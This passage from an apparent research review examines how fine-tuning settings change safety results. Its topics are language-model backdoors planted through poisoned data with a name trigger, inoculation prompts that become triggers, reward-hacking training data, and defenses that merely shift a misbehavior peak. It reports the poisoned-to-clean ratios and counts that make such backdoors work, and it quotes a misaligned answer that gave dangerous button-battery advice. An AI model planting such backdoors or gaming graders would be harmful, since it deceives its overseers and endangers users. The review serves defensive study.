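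In a second design, every training set had 30,000 lists, so all students trained for the same number of steps. The rate was 0% with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and was 0% again when all were. Past the peak, replacing more clean lists with poisoned ones weakened the backdoor. The backdoor also depended on the name. When the researchers removed names from all the examples in nine settings, the rate was 0% in all nine, including settings where it had exceeded 90%.

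These comparisons used only one learning rate for each kind of student. Using the same learning rate for every LoRA rank had created a false peak, and Clarke and colleagues note that their one-pass runs were nearly unstable when the poisoned share was high. Training the all-poison students at several learning rates would show whether they fail to learn German at every rate.

### Bird names and inoculation prompts

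The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that training GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names made it answer like someone from the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues paired 600 requests from Michael with names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that people no longer use. For the clean data, they paired requests from James or Alice with names from the same book that people still use.

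Trained on the poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. At a fixed total of 5,000 examples, the average rate was between 39% and 61% when 2% to 15% of the data was poisoned, and below 5% when none or at least 60% was.

The judge was lenient. A person read 220 answers that it had counted, all from Gemma students, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the others contained scattered archaic details, but these too appeared only in answers to Michael. The true rates are therefore lower, but the judge's leniency probably did not create the peak.

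The third experiment concerns inoculation prompting, a safety technique in which the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the technique on code that passed a visible test without solving the problem. Asking for such code during training made the model less likely to write it afterward.

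An inoculation prompt can become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues used harmless tasks with answers that exploit the grading rule, such as a definition that is little more than a list of keywords. They paired these answers with a system prompt whose only instruction was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Every training set had 970 examples.

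Trained on the poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was higher, at 15.7%, when either 20% or 27% of the examples were poisoned. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rates for those two mixes were only 4.5% and 3.7%. In one misaligned answer, the model told a worried relative to just wait after a 4-year-old might have swallowed a button battery. The researchers report each run at its worst epoch, but this raised the rate for models trained only on clean data by about one point, so it doesn't explain the nine-point difference between the mixes and the poisoned examples alone.

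A system prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt brought out part of the behavior, at rates of 9.5% and 10.7%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that more of the suppressed behavior returns when a model's internal activity under a new prompt is closer to its activity under the inoculation prompt.

### Why contrast matters: a regression example

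In every poisoned number list, either the task of continuing a list or the name Michael could account for the German. If all the data is poisoned, these two features always occur together, so their effects can't be separated. Clarke and colleagues illustrate what happens then with ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalizing large coefficients.

Let t be the part of the trait that the fit assigns to the task and g the part it assigns to the trigger, where 1 is the full trait. With p poisoned and n clean examples, the fit minimizes

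p(1 − t − g)² + n·t² + a·t² + c·g²

The first term favors solutions where the task and trigger together produce the trait, and the second favors those where the task alone produces none of it. The last two terms are the penalties. The constant c is much larger than a because a name is a much weaker feature than the whole task and needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect.

Take p = 100, a = 1 and c = 30, which has the same ratio of c to a as the paper's illustration. With no clean data, setting the derivatives to zero gives

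100(1 − t − g) = t = 30g

The task's part is therefore 30 times the trigger's, with t ≈ 0.96 and g ≈ 0.03. An everyday question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so the student shows almost none of the trait. With 100 clean examples, the condition becomes

100(1 − t − g) = 101t = 30g

Now t ≈ 0.19 and g ≈ 0.63. Assigning the trait to the task fits the data less well than before, because 100 examples show the task without the trait.

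| Clean examples | Assigned to the task (t) | Assigned to the trigger (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

*Ridge regression with 100 poisoned examples, a = 1 and c = 30.*

The general solution is

g = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. A large g requires both enough poison and enough contrasting clean data. At a fixed total, more of one means less of the other, which produces the peak. With 600 examples and q = 1, g is 0.17 when 1% are poisoned, 0.81 at 30%, 0.65 at 90% and 0.03 at 100%.

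The regression explains why there is a peak better than it explains where the peak falls. For large data sets, the formula puts the peak at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% when q is 1. A peak at 30% would require q to be about 0.18, although the clean number lists differed from the poisoned ones in little more than the name. The measured rate need not be proportional to g, but the peak stays in the same place as long as the rate rises with g.

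Measurements inside two student models are consistent with the explanation. The researchers first measured how the instruction to answer in German changed the original model's internal activity. The change was 736 units, and they called its direction the German direction. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone shifted a student's activity along that direction by 100 units for prompts from Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. Training on the mixture shifted it by 600 units for Michael and about 30 for the others.

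### Which clean examples have this effect

The formula predicts that unrelated clean data (q = 0) won't help. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with Alpaca's everyday instructions, the students never answered in German. Replacing half the lists weakened the effect without removing it. In the reward-hacking experiment, Alpaca raised misalignment under the inoculation prompt to only 9.7%, and school math problems didn't raise it at all.

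Clean examples have the opposite effect if they contain the trigger. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, kept the number of training examples fixed and replaced up to half of the unwanted answers under an inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted behavior under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced, averaged over six combinations of model and behavior. The same happens in ridge regression, where t and g both fall by half if the prompts stay the same and half of the answers lose the trait.

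When the clean examples instead used a variety of other prompts, they kept the unwanted behavior from leaking into prompts that didn't ask for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated clean examples making up 5% of the data until they filled 25% of the training positions, and leakage was about as low as with 25% or 50% distinct clean examples. The outcome therefore depends on which prompts the clean examples use as well as on the poisoned share.

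### Too little poison, and enough to work alone

Clean data can't make up for too few poisoned examples. After training on 100,000 clean lists and 400 poisoned ones, Qwen3-8B never answered in German. It did so 18.0% of the time with 500 poisoned lists and 72.0% of the time with 5,000. This is consistent with the formula, in which g can't exceed 1/(1 + c/p) however much clean data there is. The exact minimum is uncertain, because in another set of three runs with 500 poisoned lists, two never produced a German answer.

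Near the minimum number of poisoned lists, adding more clean data eventually weakens the poisoning. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, while two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%. With 200,000 clean lists, a batch of 128 contained a poisoned list only about once every three steps. Batches of 64 or fewer also produced no German, so Clarke and colleagues linked the minimum to having about one poisoned example per batch. However, smaller batches usually call for a lower learning rate, so the learning rate may have contributed to these failures.

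The height and position of the peak also vary. In a second set of runs with newly generated data and slightly different settings, the rate at a 30% poisoned share was 36.7% instead of 58.7%, and the rate peaked at a 35% share.

Gemma-3-4b can learn the backdoor from poison alone if there is enough of it. Its highest rate of German answers averaged 6% with 30,000 poisoned lists, 26% with 50,000, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000. When all the data was poisoned, the rate fell to near zero with a total of 30,000 examples but was still 74.0% with 100,000 in the one run tested. The fall therefore depends on the size of the data set as well as the share of poison. The regression doesn't account for this, because without clean data it limits g to a/(a + c), or about 3%, no matter how much poison there is.

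The formula also can't explain an experiment with a misaligned teacher, in which 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists produced a misalignment rate of 70%, but 150,000 of each produced only 26%. In the formula, increasing the numbers of both poisoned and clean lists always raises g.

Changing the LoRA rank between 1 and 64 made little difference for Gemma, unlike in the earlier experiments on animal preferences. Full fine-tuning also taught Gemma the backdoor, but in 6 of 9 runs the backdoor rate fell to zero between epochs 7 and 16 and stayed there. None of the 9 comparable LoRA runs lost the backdoor within 20 epochs. The two methods used different learning rates, so it is unclear why the backdoor faded.

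### A fixed number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs hardly depends on the amount of clean data. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

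Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They fitted this formula to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · N^(−0.86^p)

N is the total number of examples and p is the number of poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives about 61% for a data set of 1,000 examples and 49% for one of 100,000. Adding three or four poisoned examples to the larger set would make up the difference. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

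This doesn't contradict the peak at a middle share, because for each poisoned example, every fine-tuning set also included a harmful request without the trigger that was refused. The amount of ordinary instruction data varied, but this contrast was always present. In the regression, the refusals have a q near 1 and the ordinary instructions a q near 0, so adding more instructions changes nothing and the outcome depends on the number of poisoned examples. Pretraining text also contains many documents without the trigger. Souly and colleagues didn't test poisoned data without any contrast, the condition in which Clarke and colleagues found that the backdoor disappears.

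The results do conflict with a general requirement of one poisoned example per batch. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with a batch size of 1 to switch to German after a trigger. Even in a data set of 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned ones were enough for a success rate above 80%. The poisoned examples contained German answers, which probably teach the behavior much more directly than lists of numbers do.

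The number of poisoned examples required is constant only at a given learning rate. In data sets of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the highest learning rate tested, and 90 at a sixteenth of that learning rate. The timing of the poisoned examples also matters. When they all came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean training afterward brought the success rate close to zero.

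In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, and 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a more complex backdoor almost never worked when the poisoned share was very low, though the paper tested each setting with only one seed.

### Harmful data that works without contrast

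Clean data didn't create a backdoor when the harmful data was already effective alone. Clarke and colleagues trained on risky financial advice under an inoculation prompt, and 200 examples without any clean data were enough to make at least 44% of answers under that prompt misaligned. Adding clean examples mainly removed the misalignment under other prompts.

The protection from inoculation prompting also depended on the training settings. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the inoculation prompt cut the share of misaligned answers to ordinary prompts from 54.0% to 11.3%. At a learning rate of 0.0008, with a different rank and batch size, it had no clear effect.

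Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and harmless conversations mixed in different proportions. On ordinary prompts, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. The average rate over all questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code.

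Some questions didn't follow the average. On a question about what the model would wish for, misalignment fell at some points as the share of insecure code increased. On others, it appeared abruptly above a certain share. To check whether the peaks were noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the low point didn't overlap. Some such differences are likely to appear by chance when the most striking questions are picked out, so a new set of models would be a better test. Real peaks could still be hidden in the average, because questions that peak at different shares can average out to a steady rise.

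## What a result from a single fine-tuning setting can show

Plotting any of these response curves takes several training runs, or at least several checkpoints, but many researchers train at only one combination of learning rate, steps and adapter settings. Gupta and colleagues say that single configurations are routine in research on deception, emergent misalignment and similar behaviors. The practice extends beyond safety research. *Learning Rate Matters* examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, while only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together.

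A result from a single fine-tuning setting is one point on the curve relating fine-tuning strength to behavior. Gupta and colleagues suggest reporting it as the rate at which the behavior occurs under a given setting and evaluator. The evaluator belongs in the claim because changing only the judge and cut-off rule moved the misalignment rate for the same answers from 3.7% to 12.9%. Any broader claim depends on the shape of the curve, which one point can't show.

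### Five claims and four shapes

The table shows how far a result from one setting supports five common claims, depending on the true shape of the response. "Here" means at the tested setting, and the monotonic response is an increasing one.

| Claim | Monotonic | Threshold | Rise-and-fall | Learning-rate window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect can occur | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
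| It does not occur | Here and at weaker settings | Here and at weaker settings | Here only | Here only |
| It has a given size | Here; stronger training gives at least as much | Here, but a nearby setting may differ greatly | Here; the peak is at least as high | Here; the peak is at least as high |
| One method or model shows more of it | Here only, because curves can cross | Here only; the other may just change later | Here only; the order may reverse past a peak | Here only; the other may have a different window |
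| A defense removes it | Here and at weaker settings | Here and at weaker settings; it may only delay the rise | Here only; it may have moved the peak | Here only; it may have moved the window |

A positive result at one setting is enough to show that an effect can occur, whatever the shape of the response curve, but it needs a control. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of the model's coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A similar rate after training on insecure code would therefore not show that the insecurity of the code caused the misalignment.

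A negative result is weaker evidence, even at the tested setting. If none of 400 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. If the response is monotonic, the result extends to weaker training but not to stronger training, so the models that Schreiber and Goldstein found unaffected after one epoch may not be immune. If the response has a peak or a window, the result doesn't extend in either direction. A negative result also doesn't extend to different training data. A researcher who trained only on the poisoned number lists of Clarke and colleagues, without clean ones, would have found no backdoor.

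Toxicologists have long argued over a similar inference. Regulators typically test chemicals at high doses to infer the effects of low doses, which works only if the response is monotonic, as *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* explains. Vandenberg, Colborn and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Hormones and Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals* that high-dose effects can't predict low-dose effects when the response is non-monotonic. *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, confirmed such responses in certain studies, particularly for effects that act through receptors. How common they are remains in dispute, and *Implications of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals for Human Health* recommends judging each chemical separately. The comparison with fine-tuning is limited because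 a chemical's dose is one quantity, whereas learning rate, steps and data don't form a single scale. Receptors also give toxicologists some idea of where to expect a reversal, and fine-tuning has no equivalent yet. However, researchers can start every fine-tuning run from an identical copy of the model, which isn't possible with animals.

The measured size of an effect is most sensitive to the fine-tuning setting near a threshold. In the earlier logistic example with a midpoint at step 250 and k = 0.1, a study that stopped at step 228 would find a tenth of the full effect, while stopping at step 272 would give nine-tenths.

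Comparing two models at a single setting can mislead even when both responses are monotonic. Suppose the behavior rises quickly toward a ceiling of 20% in model A and slowly toward 60% in model B, following the saturating formula with τ = 50 steps for A and 500 for B. After 100 steps the rates are 17% for A and 11% for B, so A looks worse. After 500 steps the order has reversed, with rates of 20% and 38%.

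### A defense that only moves the peak

The claim that a defense removes an effect combines a comparison with a claim of absence, so it has the weaknesses of both. Suppose that without a defense, a behavior follows this curve:

f(η) = 40% × 4^(−x²), where x = log₃(η / 0.00009)

Here η is the learning rate, and x is the number of factors of three between η and the peak at 0.00009. The rate of the behavior is 40% at the peak, 10% one factor of three away on either side, and about 0.2% two factors away.

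One defense moves each point on the curve f(η) to a learning rate three times as high, giving f(η/3). Another cuts the curve to a quarter of its height at every learning rate, giving f(η)/4.

| Learning rate | No defense | Defense that shifts the curve | Defense that lowers the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.00003 | 10.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.00009 | 40.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
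| 0.00027 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.00081 | 0.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

*Invented data, for illustration only.*

A researcher who tests only at a setting of 0.00009 would report that both defenses cut misbehavior by 75%, from 40% to 10%. But the first defense doesn't lower the peak rate of misbehavior, and at 0.00027 a model with that defense is four times as likely to misbehave as one with no defense.

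Dividing the shifted curve by the original gives

f(η/3) / f(η) = 4^(2x − 1)

At a third of the peak learning rate (x = −1), this ratio is 1/64, an apparent reduction of 98%. At the peak it is 1/4. It reaches 1 at x = 0.5, a learning rate of about 0.000156, where the defense appears to have no effect. At higher learning rates the defense appears harmful. For the defense that lowers the curve, the ratio is 1/4 at every learning rate. A reduction that shrinks steadily as the learning rate rises therefore suggests that the defense shifted the curve rather than lowered it.

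In this example, one more run with each defense at 0.00027 is enough to tell the defenses apart, because the rates are 40% and 2.5%. With 400 independent answers per run, the standard errors are about 2.4 and 0.8 points. But in practice, nobody knows the size of the shift in advance. If the defense had moved the peak by a factor of 27 instead of 3, the rates at 0.00009 and 0.00027 would both have been below 0.2%, and the defense would have looked almost perfect.

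A better test is to raise the defended model's learning rate until the behavior peaks, the output breaks or the model stops learning its task. The researcher then compares that peak with the undefended model's peak, found over a similar range of learning rates. In the example, the undefended peak is 40%, and the defended peak is 40% for the shift and 10% for the reduction. If the peaks are close in height, the researcher needs several seeds at each to show that the difference isn't noise.

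The equivalent test for training time is to train the defended model longer, which needs only one run with checkpoints. If the defense only delays the behavior, the same rise will appear later. *BLOCK-EM* included such a test, and misalignment returned after the first epoch.

A shift can still be useful if the defense doesn't also shift learning of the intended task. A developer whose defended model learns its task well at a learning rate of 0.00009 can stay there and accept the behavior at a rate of 10%. But if the defense slows all learning threefold, the developer would need to triple the learning rate to get the same task performance, and the rate of the behavior would return to 40%.

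Plotting the unwanted trait against the wanted one helps distinguish these cases. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses such plots to compare several defenses. In one setup, the training data was extreme-sports recommendations translated into French. The wanted trait was speaking French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment. Across the paper's experiments, defenses that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often retained less of the wanted one. The paper's own adapters had the best average trade-off across nine setups, but the confidence intervals were too wide for firm conclusions about other setups.

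*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found a similar drawback to penalizing KL divergence from the original model. The penalty significantly reduced emergent misalignment, but it substantially impeded learning when the task required a large departure from the model's original alignment. It didn't seem to impede learning on a more realistic task. A low misalignment rate at one setting could therefore mean either that the defense works or that the model has learned less overall.

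*Antibody* (2026) reports results for a defense of the same name against harmful fine-tuning at several strengths. As training increased from 10 to 100 epochs, the harmful score of a rival defense, Booster, rose significantly, while Antibody's stayed below 10%. Booster's score also rose rapidly with the learning rate, whereas Antibody's began to rise significantly only at 0.0001. These results are much better evidence than a comparison at one setting, and they show that Antibody works over a wider range than Booster. But Antibody could produce the later rise just by shifting the response curve to higher learning rates, so the results don't establish that it lowers the peak.

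### How much settings change conclusions in practice

Safety results can differ even between runs with the same fine-tuning setting. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 harmless examples from either Alpaca or Dolly for five epochs, with five random seeds. They then measured how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled.

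Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A researcher who trained one model with a defense and one without could therefore measure a nine-point improvement even if the defense had no effect.

Fraser and colleagues' results also depended on how they sampled the answers. Scores varied when they tested the same fine-tuned model five times at a temperature of 0.7. The Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped enough that one run at each temperature could have shown the opposite. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models.

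Fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the Dolly questions made it safer than the original model after one epoch, but slightly less safe than the original after enough further training. Someone who tested it only after the first epoch would have concluded that this kind of fine-tuning improves safety.

With the human-written answers, harmfulness rose or stayed level over the five epochs, which seems to conflict with the later falls that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference. Fraser and colleagues measured compliance, and in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Llama-3.2-1B models, compliance also rose while Llama Guard's harmfulness score fell.

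Fraser and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.00002, so their experiments show how much results vary at that setting, not what happens at others. In *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, Zhu (2026) varied the learning rate in distillation experiments, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. Some distillation methods train on only a few selected tokens in each answer. Researchers usually compare these methods at one shared learning rate, assuming this treats them equally.

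Zhu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher on school mathematics problems. One version learned from every token, and another learned only from the 5% of tokens where student and teacher disagreed most.

| Training and test | Learning rate | All tokens | Selected 5% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, GSM8K | 0.0001 | +1.9 | −8.2 | 10.1 |
| LoRA, GSM8K | 0.00005 | +3.6 | −1.5 | 5.1 |
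| Full fine-tuning, GSM8K | 0.00001 | −14.3 | −48.3 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, GSM8K | 0.000002 | +4.2 | +0.6 | 3.6 |
| LoRA, MATH-500 | 0.0001 | −1.2 | −11.3 | 10.1 |
| LoRA, MATH-500 | 0.00005 | +1.3 | −9.5 | 10.9 |

*Change in accuracy from the untrained student, in percentage points, from* Zhu*.*

With LoRA on GSM8K, halving the learning rate halved the measured disadvantage of training on selected tokens. With full fine-tuning at a learning rate that published studies use, the disadvantage was 3.6 points and not statistically significant. At five times that rate, it was 34 points.

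Differences in gradient size don't explain this. Gradients varied 15.5-fold between methods, but the optimizer rescales them, and the size of each weight update relative to the learning rate was the same to within 2.2%. The updates differed in direction, so adjusting each method's learning rate to its gradient size wouldn't make the comparison fair.

The direction of the result was more stable than its size. Training on all tokens did better in every row of the table, and four selective methods kept the same ranking at both LoRA rates. But two of the six comparisons between those four methods were statistically significant at only one rate. Selecting the tokens about which the student was most uncertain beat random selection by 2.1 points at the lower rate and by 4.0 points at the higher rate. Only the 2.1-point difference was significant, because results varied more between seeds at the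 higher rate.

The main gap barely changed with the learning rate on MATH-500, so this sensitivity isn't universal. With only 325 test problems, though, the experiment could have missed a difference of 2 or 3 points. Zhu also describes mistakes in earlier versions of the work. With one seed per setting, the ranking of two methods seemed to reverse, but the reversal disappeared with three seeds. An even larger apparent effect of the learning rate came from accidentally comparing runs of different lengths.

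Comparisons of LoRA variants can change more drastically with the learning rate. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K at a learning rate of 0.000001, against 52.8% for plain LoRA. At 0.0001, plain LoRA reached 75.5%, and the best variant beat it by only 0.08 points. *Learning Rate Matters* found that ten methods scored within 0.84 points of one another on mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B once each had a suitable learning rate, though those rates differed by up to a factor of ten. The false peak over LoRA rank in subliminal learning also resulted from the choice of learning rate.

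### An effect that survived a sweep

A sweep over learning rates can also confirm a result from one setting. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four models that write out their reasoning before answering. The training data consisted of chemistry questions whose answers included no separate reasoning, and the models often stopped reasoning explicitly. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B gave valid reasoning in 0% of their chemistry answers, though their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%.

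The main experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001. To check whether the loss of reasoning depended on that choice, Twist and colleagues repeated standard fine-tuning at half and twice the rate. The loss occurred at all three rates, but its timing depended on the rate. The lower rate generally preserved reasoning for longer but also weakened learning of the chemistry task, while the higher rate made the loss faster and more pronounced. In Qwen3-8B, chemistry reasoning collapsed quickly at every rate.

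The sweep had one seed per setting and covered only a fourfold range, little more than the distance between neighboring rows in the invented example above. It can't rule out a different result at much lower or higher rates. But every training example goes to the answer without separate reasoning, so the effect is close to what the data directly teaches. That gives less reason to expect a peak here than for emergent misalignment, which concerns questions far from the training data.

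In one model, the collapse did depend on another setting, the format of the training examples. Llama-R1-8B lost all valid chemistry reasoning when the examples had no reasoning section, which is the model's default format, but kept valid reasoning in 71% of its answers when they contained an empty one. A sweep over the learning rate alone would not have revealed this difference.

### The case for testing one setting

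The best argument for testing a single setting is that one clear instance proves that an effect is possible. Betley and colleagues didn't need a response curve to show that training on insecure code can make GPT-4o misaligned. Gupta and colleagues agree that such behavioral evidence can justify monitoring and follow-up research, and they defend exploratory studies as long as researchers label them as such. This argument covers only the first row of the table of claims. Researchers need to test more settings to show which models are immune or which defense works best.

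A second argument is that many users keep the default settings, so a result at the default describes what they will get. This is a good reason to include the default in any test, especially one meant to support a claim about the size of an effect. But defaults differ between tools, and a sensible learning rate for LoRA can be about ten times too high for full fine-tuning. Commercial services may also add protections. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful than the original, which they attribute to safety measures built into the service. That result reflects the service more than the effect of fine-tuning. Users who want better task performance will also often change the learning rate, and Zhu's full fine-tuning results show that the outcome can be very different at five times a published rate.

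The compute a sweep requires is a more serious objection. Each run by Twist and colleagues took about a day on one Nvidia H200 graphics processor, including the periodic tests. The main experiments took about 40 processor-days, and the additional experiments, including the sweep, took about 21. The sweep had 12 runs, so it probably took no more than 12 of those 21 days, less than a third of the compute for the main experiments. That is a considerable amount, but many projects that can run the main experiments can also run a sweep.

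Researchers can also reduce the compute a sweep needs. Evaluating saved checkpoints gives a curve over steps without extra training, and a coarse sweep with one seed can show which settings to run with more seeds. *Learning Rate Matters* found that the best learning rate generally falls as the sharpest curvature of the loss rises, so measuring the curvature can narrow the search. But that method finds the best rate for the task, and a side effect may peak at a different rate.

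When the number of runs is fixed, testing more settings leaves fewer seeds for each. Suppose a researcher can do nine runs, and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. Nine seeds at one learning rate give an average with a standard error of 1 point, while three seeds at each of three rates give a standard error of about 1.7 points at each rate. Using all nine seeds at one rate is better for a claim about the size of an effect at a default setting, but testing three rates is better for a claim that a defense works, because the loss of precision is small compared with the 30-point difference between 10% and 40% in the invented example.

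### Choosing by task performance or by the largest effect

A researcher who runs a sweep still has to decide which setting to report. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for choosing it by performance on the intended task. Developers usually choose this way already, and it lets researchers compare defenses on a common basis instead of at arbitrary settings. The reported result then shows how a model will behave if a competent developer trains it for that task.

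Choosing the setting with the largest effect shows whether the effect can occur and how strong it can become. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss can lead to the opposite conclusion from the same data. For example, Feng and colleagues found that a preference for owls transferred strongly at some learning rates but hardly at all at the rate with the lowest loss.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues show how the choice of checkpoint affects the evaluation of the SafeLoRA defense. After ordinary LoRA training, SafeLoRA compares the weight updates with the difference between an aligned and an unaligned version of the model, and modifies updates that depart too far from it. The researchers tested 20 checkpoints for each data set, taken from five epochs of each of four adapter setups. For SafeLoRA, they selected both the most accurate checkpoint and the least harmful one.

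| Training data | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Science10k | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| ARC | 85.6% / 6.5% | 85.6% / 5.2% | 82.8% / 1.8% |
| BoolQ | 90.8% / 7.8% | 90.7% / 10.0% | 90.4% / 7.1% |

*Task accuracy / harmfulness for Llama-3.1-8B, from* Vishnubhotla and colleagues*.*

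On Science10k and BoolQ, SafeLoRA looks slightly safer than LoRA if the researcher picks its least harmful checkpoint, but less safe if they pick its most accurate one. On GSM8K, SafeLoRA's least harmful checkpoint had learned little of the task, since the original model already had 45.9% accuracy. The most accurate checkpoint was almost as safe and kept nearly all of the improvement.

The least harmful of 20 SafeLoRA checkpoints will look good partly by chance, so comparing it with a LoRA checkpoint selected for accuracy favors SafeLoRA. A fairer comparison would use the same selection rule for both methods.

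Choosing by task performance can mean taking the checkpoint that performs best or the first one that performs well enough. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on insecure code, choosing the checkpoint that had learned the most would generally mean training to the end, when the affected models were misaligned. Stopping at the first checkpoint with at least 90% of the task learning would probably have avoided misalignment in five of the seven affected runs. A researcher who reports a result chosen by task performance needs to say which rule they used.

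One useful way to evaluate a defense is to set a minimum level of task performance and report the highest rate of the unwanted behavior among the tested settings that reach it. This excludes models that are safe only because they learned nothing, and settings so extreme that no developer would keep the resulting model. It also detects a defense that only moves the peak to a different fine-tuning strength, if the tested range includes the new peak.
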